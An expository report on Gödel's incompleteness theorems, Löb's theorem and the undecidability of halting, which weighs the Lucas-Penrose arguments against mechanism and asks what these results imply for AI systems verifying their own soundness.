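# What the incompleteness theorems do and do not imply for AI self-verification and oversight

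## What do the incompleteness and undecidability theorems say, and what do they assume?

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are two results in mathematical logic that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. They limit what any one formal system, meaning a set of axioms with exact rules for deriving further statements, can prove about the whole numbers and about itself. Alan Turing and others later showed that some questions about computer programs have no general method of solution, and Henry Gordon Rice extended this to a very wide range of questions. Martin Löb worked out exactly when a system can prove that one of its own proofs would be trustworthy. Gregory Chaitin found a similar limit on proofs about the complexity of strings of symbols.

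People often cite these theorems to argue that an AI cannot verify itself, or that no one can verify an AI. Whether such an argument works depends on details that popular accounts tend to leave out, especially what each theorem assumes.

### Theories, proof and truth

A formal system, or theory, consists of axioms and rules of proof that a program can check. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA has a few axioms for "the next number after", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. Induction is infinitely many axioms, one for each property that the language of PA can express, but a program can still check whether a given sentence is one of them.

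A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The symbol S means "the next number after", so 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. One axiom of PA gives x + 0 = x, and another gives x + Sy = S(x + y). So S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0, which proves that 1 + 1 = 2. A program can check each step by comparing symbols.

Truth is different from provability. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It is true if there are no exceptions and false if there is even one, whether or not anyone has a proof in PA or any other system.

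A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. PA has an axiom that 0 is not the successor of any number, so adding the axiom S0 = 0 makes it inconsistent. By the ordinary rules of logic, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. A theory is sound if every sentence it proves is true, which is a stronger condition than consistency. Dowek (2023), in *Teaching Gödel's incompleteness theorems*, mentions a toy theory whose only axiom is that any two things are equal. This theory is consistent, because the axiom holds in a world with a single object, but it is not sound as a theory of the natural numbers, because they are not all equal.

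The toy theory is also complete, meaning that for every sentence of its language, it proves either that sentence or its negation. "Complete" has a different meaning in discussions of verification, where it describes a checker, which is any procedure that approves or rejects something, such as a proof, a program or an AI system. A checker is sound if it never approves a bad case and complete if it never rejects a good one.

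Whether a checker is complete is a separate question from whether a theory is complete. PA is an incomplete theory, yet a simple program can check whether a list of sentences is a valid PA proof, and that program is both a sound and a complete checker. A checker can also be incomplete for reasons that don't involve any theory's completeness. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes "deciders", which take a program and output HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. If NONHALT counts as approval and the other two outputs as rejection, a correct decider is a sound checker for the property "runs forever". It is incomplete because it outputs UNKNOWN for some programs that do run forever.

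### Gödel's two theorems

The first incompleteness theorem, in the form it has had since J. Barkley Rosser improved it in 1936, is this:

> If a theory has mechanically checkable axioms, contains enough arithmetic and is consistent, then there is a sentence in its language that it neither proves nor refutes.

All the hypotheses are needed. If the axioms did not have to be mechanically checkable, one could take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom. The resulting theory would be sound and complete, but useless, because no program could tell which sentences were axioms. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so it is trivially complete.

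"Enough arithmetic" usually means Robinson arithmetic, which has seven axioms for the next number, addition and multiplication, and no induction. A theory in another language, such as set theory, also qualifies if Robinson arithmetic can be translated into it. This is a weak requirement, but some interesting theories don't meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* lists several, including the arithmetic of natural numbers with addition alone, the elementary algebra of the real numbers, and elementary Euclidean geometry. These three are complete, and a program can decide every sentence in each. The theorem doesn't apply to the theory of the real numbers, even though it has both addition and multiplication, because the whole numbers can't be defined within it.

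To construct a sentence about its own provability, Gödel first gave every formula and every proof a code number, in such a way that a program can convert formulas to numbers and back. "This list of sentences is a proof of that sentence" then becomes a checkable relation between two numbers, which arithmetic can express. So for each sentence A, there is an arithmetic sentence □A, called the provability statement, that is true exactly when some number codes a proof of A in the theory.

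A self-referential sentence can be built from a formula with a blank where a number can go. Let B be the formula "if the blank in the formula with code __ is filled with that code, the resulting sentence has no proof in the theory", and let b be B's code. Filling B's blank with b gives a sentence G. G states that the sentence obtained by filling B's blank with b has no proof, and that sentence is G itself. The theory therefore proves that G is equivalent to ¬□G ("G has no proof"). The argument needs only this equivalence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading anything more into talk of sentences that describe themselves.

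Now suppose the theory proves G. Then a proof exists, and checking it is a finite computation that the theory can reproduce, so the theory also proves □G. But from G it proves ¬□G, which is a contradiction. So if the theory is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because G is true exactly when it has no proof in the theory. The popular phrase "true but unprovable" leaves out the assumption that the theory is consistent.

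The other half of the argument shows that the theory does not prove ¬G either. Here Gödel had to assume slightly more than consistency, because a consistent theory might still prove □G even though □G is false. Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a different sentence, equivalent to "for every proof of this sentence there is a proof of its negation with a smaller code".

By the second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with mechanically checkable axioms and enough arithmetic does not prove ¬□(0 = 1), the standard way to express its own consistency in arithmetic. The theory can reproduce the argument that consistency makes G unprovable, so it proves "if ¬□(0 = 1), then G". If it also proved ¬□(0 = 1), it would prove G, which is impossible because the theory is consistent.

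The standard proofs of the second theorem need a little more arithmetic than the first theorem does, namely some induction, which PA has and Robinson arithmetic lacks. They also need □ to express provability in a normal way, so that the theory can prove basic facts about its own proofs, such as that whatever follows from provable sentences is provable. This condition matters because Rosser devised an artificial substitute for □ with which the theory does prove its "consistency", even though the substitute picks out exactly the same provable sentences if the theory is consistent. *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) treats this dependence on how provability is expressed as an essential difference between the two theorems.

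The second theorem also gives a less artificial example of a consistent theory that is not sound: PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, so adding this axiom creates no contradiction. The enlarged theory is then consistent, but the added axiom is false.

### Löb, Turing, Rice and Chaitin

A theory's reflection principle is the scheme "if A is provable in this theory, then A", in symbols □A → A, which expresses the theory's soundness. Löb's theorem (1955) states that a theory containing enough arithmetic proves □A → A, for its own notion of provability, only when it already proves A.

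The halting theorem states that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program eventually stops when run on that input. Textbooks credit this to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* that the paper never discusses halting. Turing proved that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever print a given symbol, a question that translates easily into the one about halting. Stephen Kleene gave the now familiar argument in 1952. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

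Rice's theorem is also about all programs. A behavioural property of a program depends only on what the program computes, not on how its code is written. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given behavioural property, unless every program has it or none does. Rice (1953) states this in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* as "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". The theorem doesn't cover properties that aren't behavioural, such as whether a program has fewer than a thousand lines or whether it stops within a thousand steps on a given input. Both are easy to decide, so Sakharov's looser gloss in MathWorld, that only trivial properties of programs are decidable, goes too far.

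Chaitin's theorem, from the 1970s, limits what a theory can prove about the complexity of strings. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For any theory that meets the hypotheses of Gödel's first theorem, there is a number L such that the theory cannot prove of any specific string that its complexity exceeds L, even though the complexity of all but finitely many strings does.

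Logicians call a sentence "undecidable" when a theory neither proves nor refutes it, and they call a question about infinitely many cases "undecidable" when no single program answers it correctly in every case. From here on, this report uses the word only in the second sense. Incompleteness follows from the undecidability of halting, as Dowek shows in what he calls the computer scientist's proof. Suppose a sound theory with checkable axioms and enough arithmetic were complete. To find out whether a program halts, one could list the theory's proofs until a proof of "it halts" or "it does not halt" turned up. One would turn up because the theory is complete, and its conclusion would be true because the theory is sound. This procedure would decide halting for every program, which is impossible.

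### What the theorems leave open

People who argue from these theorems often go wrong by forgetting one of three facts. The simplest is that unprovability is relative to a theory. If one theory does not prove A, another trivially does, because one can add A as an axiom. Goodstein's theorem is a less trivial example. It states that number sequences of a certain kind always come down to 0, however fast they grow at first. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944, and in 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA does not prove it. Similarly, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936 using induction along an ordering longer than the natural numbers. PA cannot justify that principle, though many mathematicians find it unobjectionable.

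The stronger theory has an unprovable sentence of its own, so adding axioms this way never produces a complete theory (Dowek reports that students often imagine somebody just forgot an axiom). Anyone who relies on the stronger theory also has to trust its extra axioms. Proving a sentence that standard set theory cannot prove requires axioms that mathematicians do not yet agree on.

If a program halts on some input with some output, even a theory as weak as Robinson arithmetic proves that it does, and that the output is the only one. The proof retraces the computation, so Gödel's theorems never rule out a proof that a particular finite run gave a particular result. Such a proof may still be too long to write down. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, the six-state machine that holds the current record for running long and then stopping takes a number of steps far too large to write out in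 ordinary digits. A proof that retraced them all would be at least as hopeless to write down. The guarantee doesn't cover programs that run forever, because they have no final step for a proof to reach, and some true sentences of the form "this program never halts" are unprovable.

Lastly, an undecidable class contains a great many members that people can settle one by one. Here is a ten-line program, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, with a counter added:

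```
a = int(input())
b = int(input())
steps = 0
while b > 0:
    r = a % b
    a = b
    b = r
    steps = steps + 1
print(a)
print(steps)
```

This program always halts. Each pass through the loop replaces b with the remainder of a division by b, which is smaller than b and never negative, and a whole number cannot keep shrinking forever without dropping below 0. PA can reproduce this proof by induction, which covers infinitely many inputs at once. The proof is compatible with the halting theorem, which rules out a single program that correctly answers the same question for every program.

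For other programs of about the same length, it is much harder to tell whether they halt. One such program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture was still open in September 2026, when 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reported that an AI had proved a weaker form of it. The difficulty is specific to this program, and the halting theorem does not imply that it will last.

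A volunteer project on Turing machines, which are very simple model computers, gives the best evidence of how far case-by-case work can go. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that any five-state machine that halts when started on a blank tape does so within 47,176,870 steps, and that one machine runs for exactly that long. Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. The proof required settling whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. No single program can decide halting for every machine, so the team wrote many specialised deciders, which left 13 machines that needed individual proofs. One of those behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it falls into a repeating loop. The proof assistant Coq has checked the whole argument.

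Six-state machines are already harder. BusyBeaverWiki describes one, Antihydra, and whether it halts depends on an open problem resembling the Collatz conjecture. Some larger machines can still be settled. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 744-state machine that halts exactly if the Riemann hypothesis is false. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude have since proved the hypothesis in a form that the proof checker Lean accepts, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* records, so that machine runs forever.

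Gödel's theorems limit what can be proved about some individual programs. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove that it never halts. Adding the axiom "ZF is consistent" to ZF gives a theory that does prove it. Later constructions are smaller, and theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on the social network Mathstodon, put the record at 549 states for set theory with the axiom of choice.

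### Questions to put to an argument from these theorems

1. Which theory, or which class of programs, is it about? For Gödel's and Löb's theorems, there should be a theory with checkable axioms, enough arithmetic and, for Gödel's, consistency. "The AI" is not yet a theory. For Turing's and Rice's theorems the class has to be infinite and varied enough: for any finite list of programs, some program gives all the right answers, if only by looking them up in a table.

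2. Which sentence is unprovable, or which question is undecidable? "It cannot prove everything" names no sentence. Once the argument names one, it is worth asking whether some other acceptable theory proves it, or whether the undecidable question has a decidable neighbour that would do as well, such as "does it stop within an hour?" in place of "does it ever stop?".

3. Why does safety depend on that sentence or that question? Somebody who wants a guarantee about one controller needs a proof about that controller. A method that works for every possible program would be more than the job requires, and a checker that sometimes answers "unknown" may be enough if the designers are free to build something else whenever it does.

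## Do Gödel's theorems show that people can know truths no machine can?

Anyone who follows the proof of Gödel's first theorem is likely to feel they have seen that the sentence G is true, although the theory does not prove it. If a computer can only produce what some theory proves, the reader seems to have done something the computer cannot. John Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, and Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, turned this feeling into arguments against mechanism, the view that a machine could in principle do everything a human mind does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if Lucas is right, nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human being.

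Most logicians who have examined these arguments reject them, but they don't all reject the same premise.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, presented his argument as a game. A mechanist specifies a machine and claims that it is a complete model of Lucas's mind. Lucas then looks for something that he can do and the machine cannot. In its strongest form the argument runs:

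1. The machine has a fixed stock of initial assumptions and types of operation. One can write these down as the axioms and rules of a theory F, so that the machine can produce as true exactly what F proves.
2. If F is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel sentence, G(F).
3. Lucas knows that he is consistent. So if the machine is a model of him, he knows that F is consistent.
4. Anyone who knows that F is consistent can work out that G(F) is true.
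5. So Lucas knows a truth that the machine cannot produce, and the machine is not a complete model of his mind.

If the mechanist proposes a better machine, Lucas repeats the argument. He granted that machines may outdo people at nearly everything else, since he needs only one difference between mind and machine. Turing had objected in 1950 that this is a "petty triumph" over a single machine, because some other machine could produce the missing sentence. Lucas replied that mechanism requires one machine that does everything the mind does.

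A mechanist might also have the machine add its own Gödel sentence as an axiom, then the Gödel sentence of the enlarged theory, and so on without end. Lucas correctly pointed out that a finite rule generates all these axioms, so the machine still corresponds to a theory with a Gödel sentence of its own. One can add this sentence too and carry on, but keeping track of the stages then takes transfinite ordinals, which continue the counting past all the natural numbers. The logician Solomon Feferman, who worked on such sequences, agrees with Penrose in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995) that no algorithm laid down in advance can carry the process through all the relevant ordinals. Nobody has shown that people can do it either. The philosopher David Chalmers suggests in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that the step just beyond a machine's reach may be too complex for us as well.

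Hilary Putnam had published the main objection in 1960, against a shorter version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Gödel's method only lets a person prove "if F is consistent, then G(F)", and F proves that conditional too. To conclude G(F), the person must know that F is consistent, and Putnam saw no reason to expect this if F is very complicated. He therefore denied step 3. Even if F is a model of Lucas and Lucas knows that he himself is consistent, he can't conclude that F is consistent unless he also knows that F is a model of him.

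Other logicians have made the same point. George Boolos doubted that people can see that even standard set theory is consistent. He thought we might be in the position of Gottlob Frege, who saw nothing wrong with his own system until Bertrand Russell sent him a contradiction in 1902. Torkel Franzén stresses in *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005) that Gödel's proof shows only that if a theory is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. Any confidence that the theory is consistent has to come from somewhere else.

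Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, adds the Riemann hypothesis to PA as an axiom. The resulting theory is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, and in 2018 nobody knew whether it was. Lucas could answer that an idealised mind would find out in principle. But a mind that could determine whether any given theory is consistent could also determine whether any given program runs forever. No machine can do that, so anyone who assumes that the mind can has assumed Lucas's conclusion.

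Lucas recognized that his argument was weakest in assuming that minds are consistent. He held that a mind may assert its own consistency on informal grounds, because people drop contradictions when they notice them, will not assert just anything, and must assume their own consistency to think at all. When Putnam suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines, Lucas answered that people are fallible but correct themselves, whereas every statement can be proved in an inconsistent theory.

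This defence applies a looser standard to Lucas than to the machine. If beliefs held on good informal grounds count as knowledge for him, they should count for the machine too, and a machine could hold such beliefs about itself alongside what it proves. If only proof counts, Lucas has not proved that he is consistent, because resolving to remove contradictions whenever they turn up does not show that there are none.

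Lucas allowed that people might someday build something so complicated that it had a mind of its own, but said that it would then no longer be a machine in his sense. This one exception would not cover software, because a program on a digital computer is still a program however large it gets, so step 1 of his argument would apply to it.

### Penrose's argument from the soundness of mathematics

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He applied it to the methods that mathematicians share, rather than to one person's mind:

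1. Suppose that mathematicians establish truths of arithmetic by following an algorithm, and let F be the corresponding theory.
2. Mathematicians can know that F is sound. They would not rely on axioms or rules that they found dubious, and if they see that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, they see that everything F proves is true.
3. So they can know that F is consistent, and hence that G(F) is true.
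4. F does not prove G(F). So it leaves out something that mathematicians can establish, contrary to the supposition.

Without premise 2, the argument still shows that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they can know to be sound. Penrose (1996), replying to nine commentators on *Shadows of the Mind*, noted that none of them disputed this weaker conclusion. Chalmers explicitly accepts it but sees no threat to AI, because the algorithm behind human mathematics might be sound even if we cannot tell that it is.

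He denies premise 2 because it assumes F is a simple list of axioms and rules. F might instead correspond to a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can always convert such a program into axioms and rules that yield the same statements, but a single "rule" may be about as complex as the original program. People could rely on such a rule all their lives without being able to check it.

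Penrose concedes that an algorithm of this kind is logically possible, but finds it far-fetched. It would have to correctly answer mathematical questions that standard set theory cannot settle, and such questions did not affect our ancestors' survival. He thinks natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding instead. That is plausible, but he relies on the Gödelian argument to conclude that this capacity cannot be an algorithm, so he cannot use that claim to support the argument.

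Penrose has a separate answer for AI. He argues that even if the finished system is unimaginably complicated, its builders know the procedures that produced it, such as the training of neural networks, and could in principle work out F from them. This describes modern AI fairly well. But a training procedure at most determines which F results, and someone who knows the procedure completely may still not know whether everything F proves is true.

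Mathematicians also make mistakes, so Gödel's theorem might seem not to apply to real mathematics. Penrose replies that they can correct their mistakes, and that he is concerned with what they can perceive in principle. In 1998 Stewart Shapiro questioned whether this idealisation is well defined, since it isn't clear exactly which sentences a mathematician free of error, fatigue and death could establish. Geoffrey LaForte, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in the same year that Penrose's reasoning depends on switching between precise and imprecise senses of its key terms. In its precise sense, "sound" describes a theory, but no one has specified which theory Penrose is describing when he calls human understanding sound.

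Feferman found several technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*, including Penrose's claim that if F is consistent, it stays consistent when one adds G(F). A counterexample is the earlier consistent but unsound theory, PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent. If F is this theory, G(F) is true and amounts to the statement that F is consistent. But if F is consistent, so is PA, which contradicts the added axiom. Adding a Gödel sentence, even a true one, can therefore make a consistent theory inconsistent.

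Feferman did not think that such slips alone refuted the argument. He objected instead that mathematicians need no special insight into truth to recognise that G(F) holds. They can often prove that F is consistent by reducing its consistency to that of a theory they have better reason to trust. Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he said that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that view for him.

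### "Suppose I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that avoids Putnam's objection. It does not require anyone to look at F and see that it is sound. A mathematician who comes across F reasons as follows, where "I am F" is short for "F captures every method of mathematical proof available to humans":

1. Suppose I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On my supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
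3. So the Gödel sentence of F′, G(F′), is true.
4. F′ does not prove G(F′), by Gödel's theorem.
5. But I have just derived G(F′) from the supposition that I am F, and F′ is meant to capture everything that I can derive from it.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning works for any other theory.

Chalmers took this version far more seriously than the others. He traced the contradiction to step 2, and specifically to the claim to know that one's own methods are sound. His argument adapts one that he credits to Daryl McCullough, another of the commentators, whose own review is McCullough (1995), *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*

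Chalmers considers any system that can do the arithmetic of PA and has beliefs about its beliefs. B(A) means "the system believes A". He assumes that whenever the system asserts A, it can also assert B(A); that it knows this about itself; and that it knows that it believes the consequences of its beliefs. Gödel's construction gives a sentence D for which the system asserts that D is equivalent to ¬B(D). If the system believes D, then it believes B(D) and, by the equivalence, also ¬B(D). So it can assert "if B(D), then B(0 = 1)".

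Suppose that the system also asserts its own consistency, ¬B(0 = 1). Then it can assert ¬B(D), and therefore D. But once it has asserted D, it can assert B(D), which contradicts ¬B(D). None of the assumptions requires the system to be a computer. Claiming to know its own consistency leads any such reasoner to contradict itself, so Penrose cannot attribute the contradiction to the supposition that the reasoner is F.

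Penrose answers that a reasoner can trust itself if its only claims are that particular computations never halt. He imagines a system that asserts all the true claims of this kind and no others. The system can believe that it is sound without contradiction, because D is not such a claim and the system never has to assert or deny it.

The example works, but the restriction causes a problem for step 5. The first half of "If I am F, then G(F′)" is about what humans can prove, so the sentence is not a claim that a computation never halts. If F covers only claims about computations, F′ may not capture what the mathematician derived. If F also covers sentences about human provability, the mathematician has to trust F on those sentences, and Penrose's restricted example does not show that this is safe.

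Logicians have since tried to formalise Penrose's argument, and the results give it little support. Shapiro in 2003 and Per Lindström in 2001 and 2006 found it inconclusive. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, shows that it needs notions of truth and provability that apply to sentences about truth and provability themselves, which is where paradoxes such as "this sentence is false" arise. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory can formalise the argument in a straightforward way. A repaired version works in one reasonable theory, but only by relying on a feature that the paper calls pathological.

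### What the AI mathematics of 2026 changes

Part of the appeal of these arguments has always been the informal impression that mathematicians find proofs by insight and that insight isn't mechanical. Feferman, who rejected the Gödelian argument, still held that machines cannot share the understanding that goes into finding a proof. Penrose expected that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer that lacked genuine understanding. He did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could keep up the fluent conversation he had written for a fictional robot mathematician in his book.

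The events of 2026 count heavily against this informal case. On October 6, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company counts 63% of the problems as fully solved, and that 42% of the results have a complete certificate from the proof checker Lean. By the time they wrote, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which they consider normal for work at the frontier. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so it would be hard to attribute the whole collection to brute search.

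In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer, who found one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two quite unrelated problems, calls the solutions "deeply creative". By December, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, was describing frontier AI as superhuman at solving open problems, and reported that AIs, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of them in the last few months. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) still wants human understanding at the centre of mathematics, but he presents this as a goal worth working for, and allows that people might choose to leave the understanding to AI models too.

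Machine-made theorems have not changed the formal argument. Lucas granted in 1961 that machines might outdo people at everything except their own Gödel sentences, so no list of such theorems refutes him. Every proof that Lean accepts is a proof in one formal system, and Gödel's theorem applies to that system. These results also do not show that human mathematicians are machines, because different processes can arrive at the same theorems.

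Koellner chose the Riemann hypothesis as his example because nobody could tell whether PA plus the hypothesis was consistent. People now know that it is, but only because of the proof by Alpöge and Claude, so they learned it with a machine's help rather than seeing it for themselves.

### Knowing that one is a machine, and knowing which one

Paul Benacerraf asked in 1967 what follows from Gödel's theorems if Lucas's conclusion doesn't. Suppose a reasoner is sound and can prove exactly what some theory F proves. If it could also prove that F is the theory that matches it, and that everything it proves is true, then it could prove that F is sound, and so that G(F) is true. But F does not prove G(F), so the reasoner can't either. It therefore can't prove both of those things about itself.

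A sound machine cannot prove both what its own program is and that it is sound. Benacerraf concluded that he might well be a machine, but one that cannot find out which machine it is. Lucas replied that his argument can be used to refute any particular machine that a mechanist proposes. That may be so, but mechanism could still be true, because a machine could match a person even if nobody ever identified it.

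Gödel had reached much the same view in a 1951 lecture. He argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole-number equations that no proof the human mind can conceive will ever settle, or both. Koellner reconstructs the reasoning. Let K be the set of arithmetical sentences that an idealised mathematician can prove, and assume that they are all true. If no machine produces exactly K, the mind surpasses every machine. If some machine does, then K is the set of theorems of a sound theory, so by Gödel's first theorem some true sentence lies outside K. The mathematician can never prove that sentence, and cannot refute it because it is true.

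Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he did not think he had proved either belief. He claimed to have shown only that either the mind surpasses every machine or some problems are absolutely unsolvable, or both.

William Reinhardt made these questions precise in the 1980s by treating "the idealised mind can prove A" as a notion with axioms of its own. Koellner uses a system of this kind, called EAT, and is generous to the opponents of mechanism. He grants the idealised mind every truth of pure logic, including those too long for any person to read. The mind also knows the consequences of what it knows, knows only truths, knows what it knows, and knows all of this about itself. EAT proves Gödel's disjunction. What it allows the mind to know about being a machine is more surprising:

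| Claim about the idealised mind | Consistent with EAT? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly what it can prove | Yes | Reinhardt |
| It knows that some machine does | Yes | Timothy Carlson |
| There is a particular machine that it knows to be the one | No | Reinhardt |

It is like knowing that one ticket in a raffle will win without knowing which. Carlson's result, published in 2000, was the hard one to prove, and it confirmed a conjecture of Reinhardt's. Together the results mean that nobody can refute mechanism from EAT's axioms alone. An opponent of mechanism needs a further premise, and Koellner finds it hard to see what that premise could be, since EAT already covers every assumption that Lucas and the early Penrose made explicit.

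These results do not show that the mind is a machine. *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) separates the question of whether the mind is a machine from the narrower question of whether the first incompleteness theorem proves that it isn't. Koellner's results answer the narrower question for an idealised mind that satisfies his axioms, and he has doubts about whether the idealisation makes sense at all.

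### A machine that can read its own program

Benacerraf's limit matters little in practice for people, because nobody knows the program of their own brain, if it has one, and introspection will not reveal it. An AI's code and trained parameters, however, are files, and its developers can let it read them. A program can also, in principle, contain its own description, because Kleene proved that one can write a program for almost any task so that it can also use its own complete text.

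PA is a simple example. The provability statement □A is built from a description of PA's axioms and rules, so a machine that lists PA's theorems can use a description of its own program in its proofs. If PA is consistent, the machine will never list the sentence that expresses PA's consistency.

So an AI that can prove what its program is cannot use the way out that Benacerraf left for people, which is not to know which machine one is. If such an AI is sound, it cannot also prove that it is sound. In EAT's terms, it has to give up the axiom that the idealised mind knows that whatever it knows is true. Löb's theorem sets out exactly how much it has to give up.

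Chalmers points out that anyone who learns their own program from outside, for instance from a brain scan, has used a resource that the program did not contain. An AI that reads its own files and accepts "I am F" has added that claim as a premise rather than proved it, and now reasons from F plus the premise. It may be able to prove that F is consistent. But it now relies on the larger theory, which it still cannot prove sound unless the new premise has made that theory inconsistent.

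We also have to decide what counts as the AI's theory. Boolos complained that calling the mind a machine leaves "entirely open just how it is so represented", and the same is true of calling an AI a theory. If F contains everything a chatbot would say in any conversation, F is almost certainly inconsistent and Gödel's theorems don't apply. If F contains only what the chatbot can get Lean to accept, then F contains nothing beyond what Lean's formal system proves, and a mathematician who trusts a stronger theory can prove that Lean's system is consistent.

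Being human gives the mathematician no advantage here. A second AI that uses the stronger theory can give the same proof, and so can the first AI if it accepts the stronger axioms. Each would still be unable to prove the soundness of the theory it was then using.

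## Can a reasoning system prove that its own reasoning is sound?

By Löb's theorem, a theory with enough arithmetic proves "if A is provable in this theory, then A" (□A → A) only when it already proves A. The theorem's proof does not use the concept of truth.

### The derivation of Löb's theorem

The proof needs three facts about provability, which Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, lists as the derivability conditions. They hold for any theory T that has some induction, such as PA, and for all sentences A and B:

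- **D1.** If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- **D2.** T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **D3.** T proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because checking a proof is a finite computation that T can reproduce. D2 holds because T proves that a proof of A → B and a proof of A can always be combined into a proof of B. D3 is D1 formalized in T. D3 can fail in Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction.

Now choose any sentence A. The method that produced Gödel's sentence G also produces a sentence L which T proves equivalent to □L → A. So L states that if L is provable, then A. Suppose that T proves □A → A. Then T proves each of these lines:

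1. L ↔ (□L → A), by the construction of L.
2. □(L → (□L → A)), by D1 from one half of line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → A), by D2 from line 2.
4. □(□L → A) → (□□L → □A), by D2.
5. □L → (□□L → □A), from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → □□L, by D3.
7. □L → □A, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □A → A, the assumption.
9. □L → A, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □L, by D1 from line 10.
12. A, from lines 9 and 11.

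T proves the first seven lines for any A, so the conclusion depends on line 8. The argument resembles an old paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then A", which seems to prove anything. Replacing "true" with "provable" blocks the paradox because a proof that L is provable no longer yields A, but line 8 restores that inference.

The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is 0 = 1. T proves that 0 = 1 is false, so in T the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that T is consistent. If T proves its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1. Grobner notes that Robert Jeroslow found a slightly different consistency statement for which D1 and D2 are enough, without D3.

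### What is lost

If T already proves A, it trivially proves the reflection principle for A, □A → A. T proves the principle for no other sentences, so the instances it can prove add nothing to what it already proves.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and illustrates the original theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, which was open in 2016. Goodstein's theorem is a clearer example, because mathematicians know that it is true and that PA does not prove it (if PA is consistent). By Löb's theorem, PA does not prove the conditional "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds". The conditional is still true, because Goodstein's theorem is true.

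The reasoner loses only the inference from "a proof of A exists" to A. For any particular number n, PA proves "if n codes a proof of A, then A". If n codes such a proof, PA proves A; otherwise, PA proves that n doesn't code one. The conditional follows in both cases. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) credits Gödel with first noticing this. So a reasoner who has the proof itself can check it and conclude A as usual.

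This can still be expensive. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that may take some action only after it has proved A. Suppose it finds a short proof that A is provable, but the shortest proof of A itself is astronomically long. The machine can't act. Its designers could tell it to accept □A as well as A, which handles this case, but not the case where it has proved only "A or □A". If the machine is sound, A is true either way, yet the machine may be unable to prove A or to prove □A. (The same gap causes trouble for agents that must trust successors.)

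A theory's inability to prove its own consistency may not be a loss. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency and every instance of its own reflection principle, so someone who doubts a theory T learns nothing from a proof in T that T is consistent.

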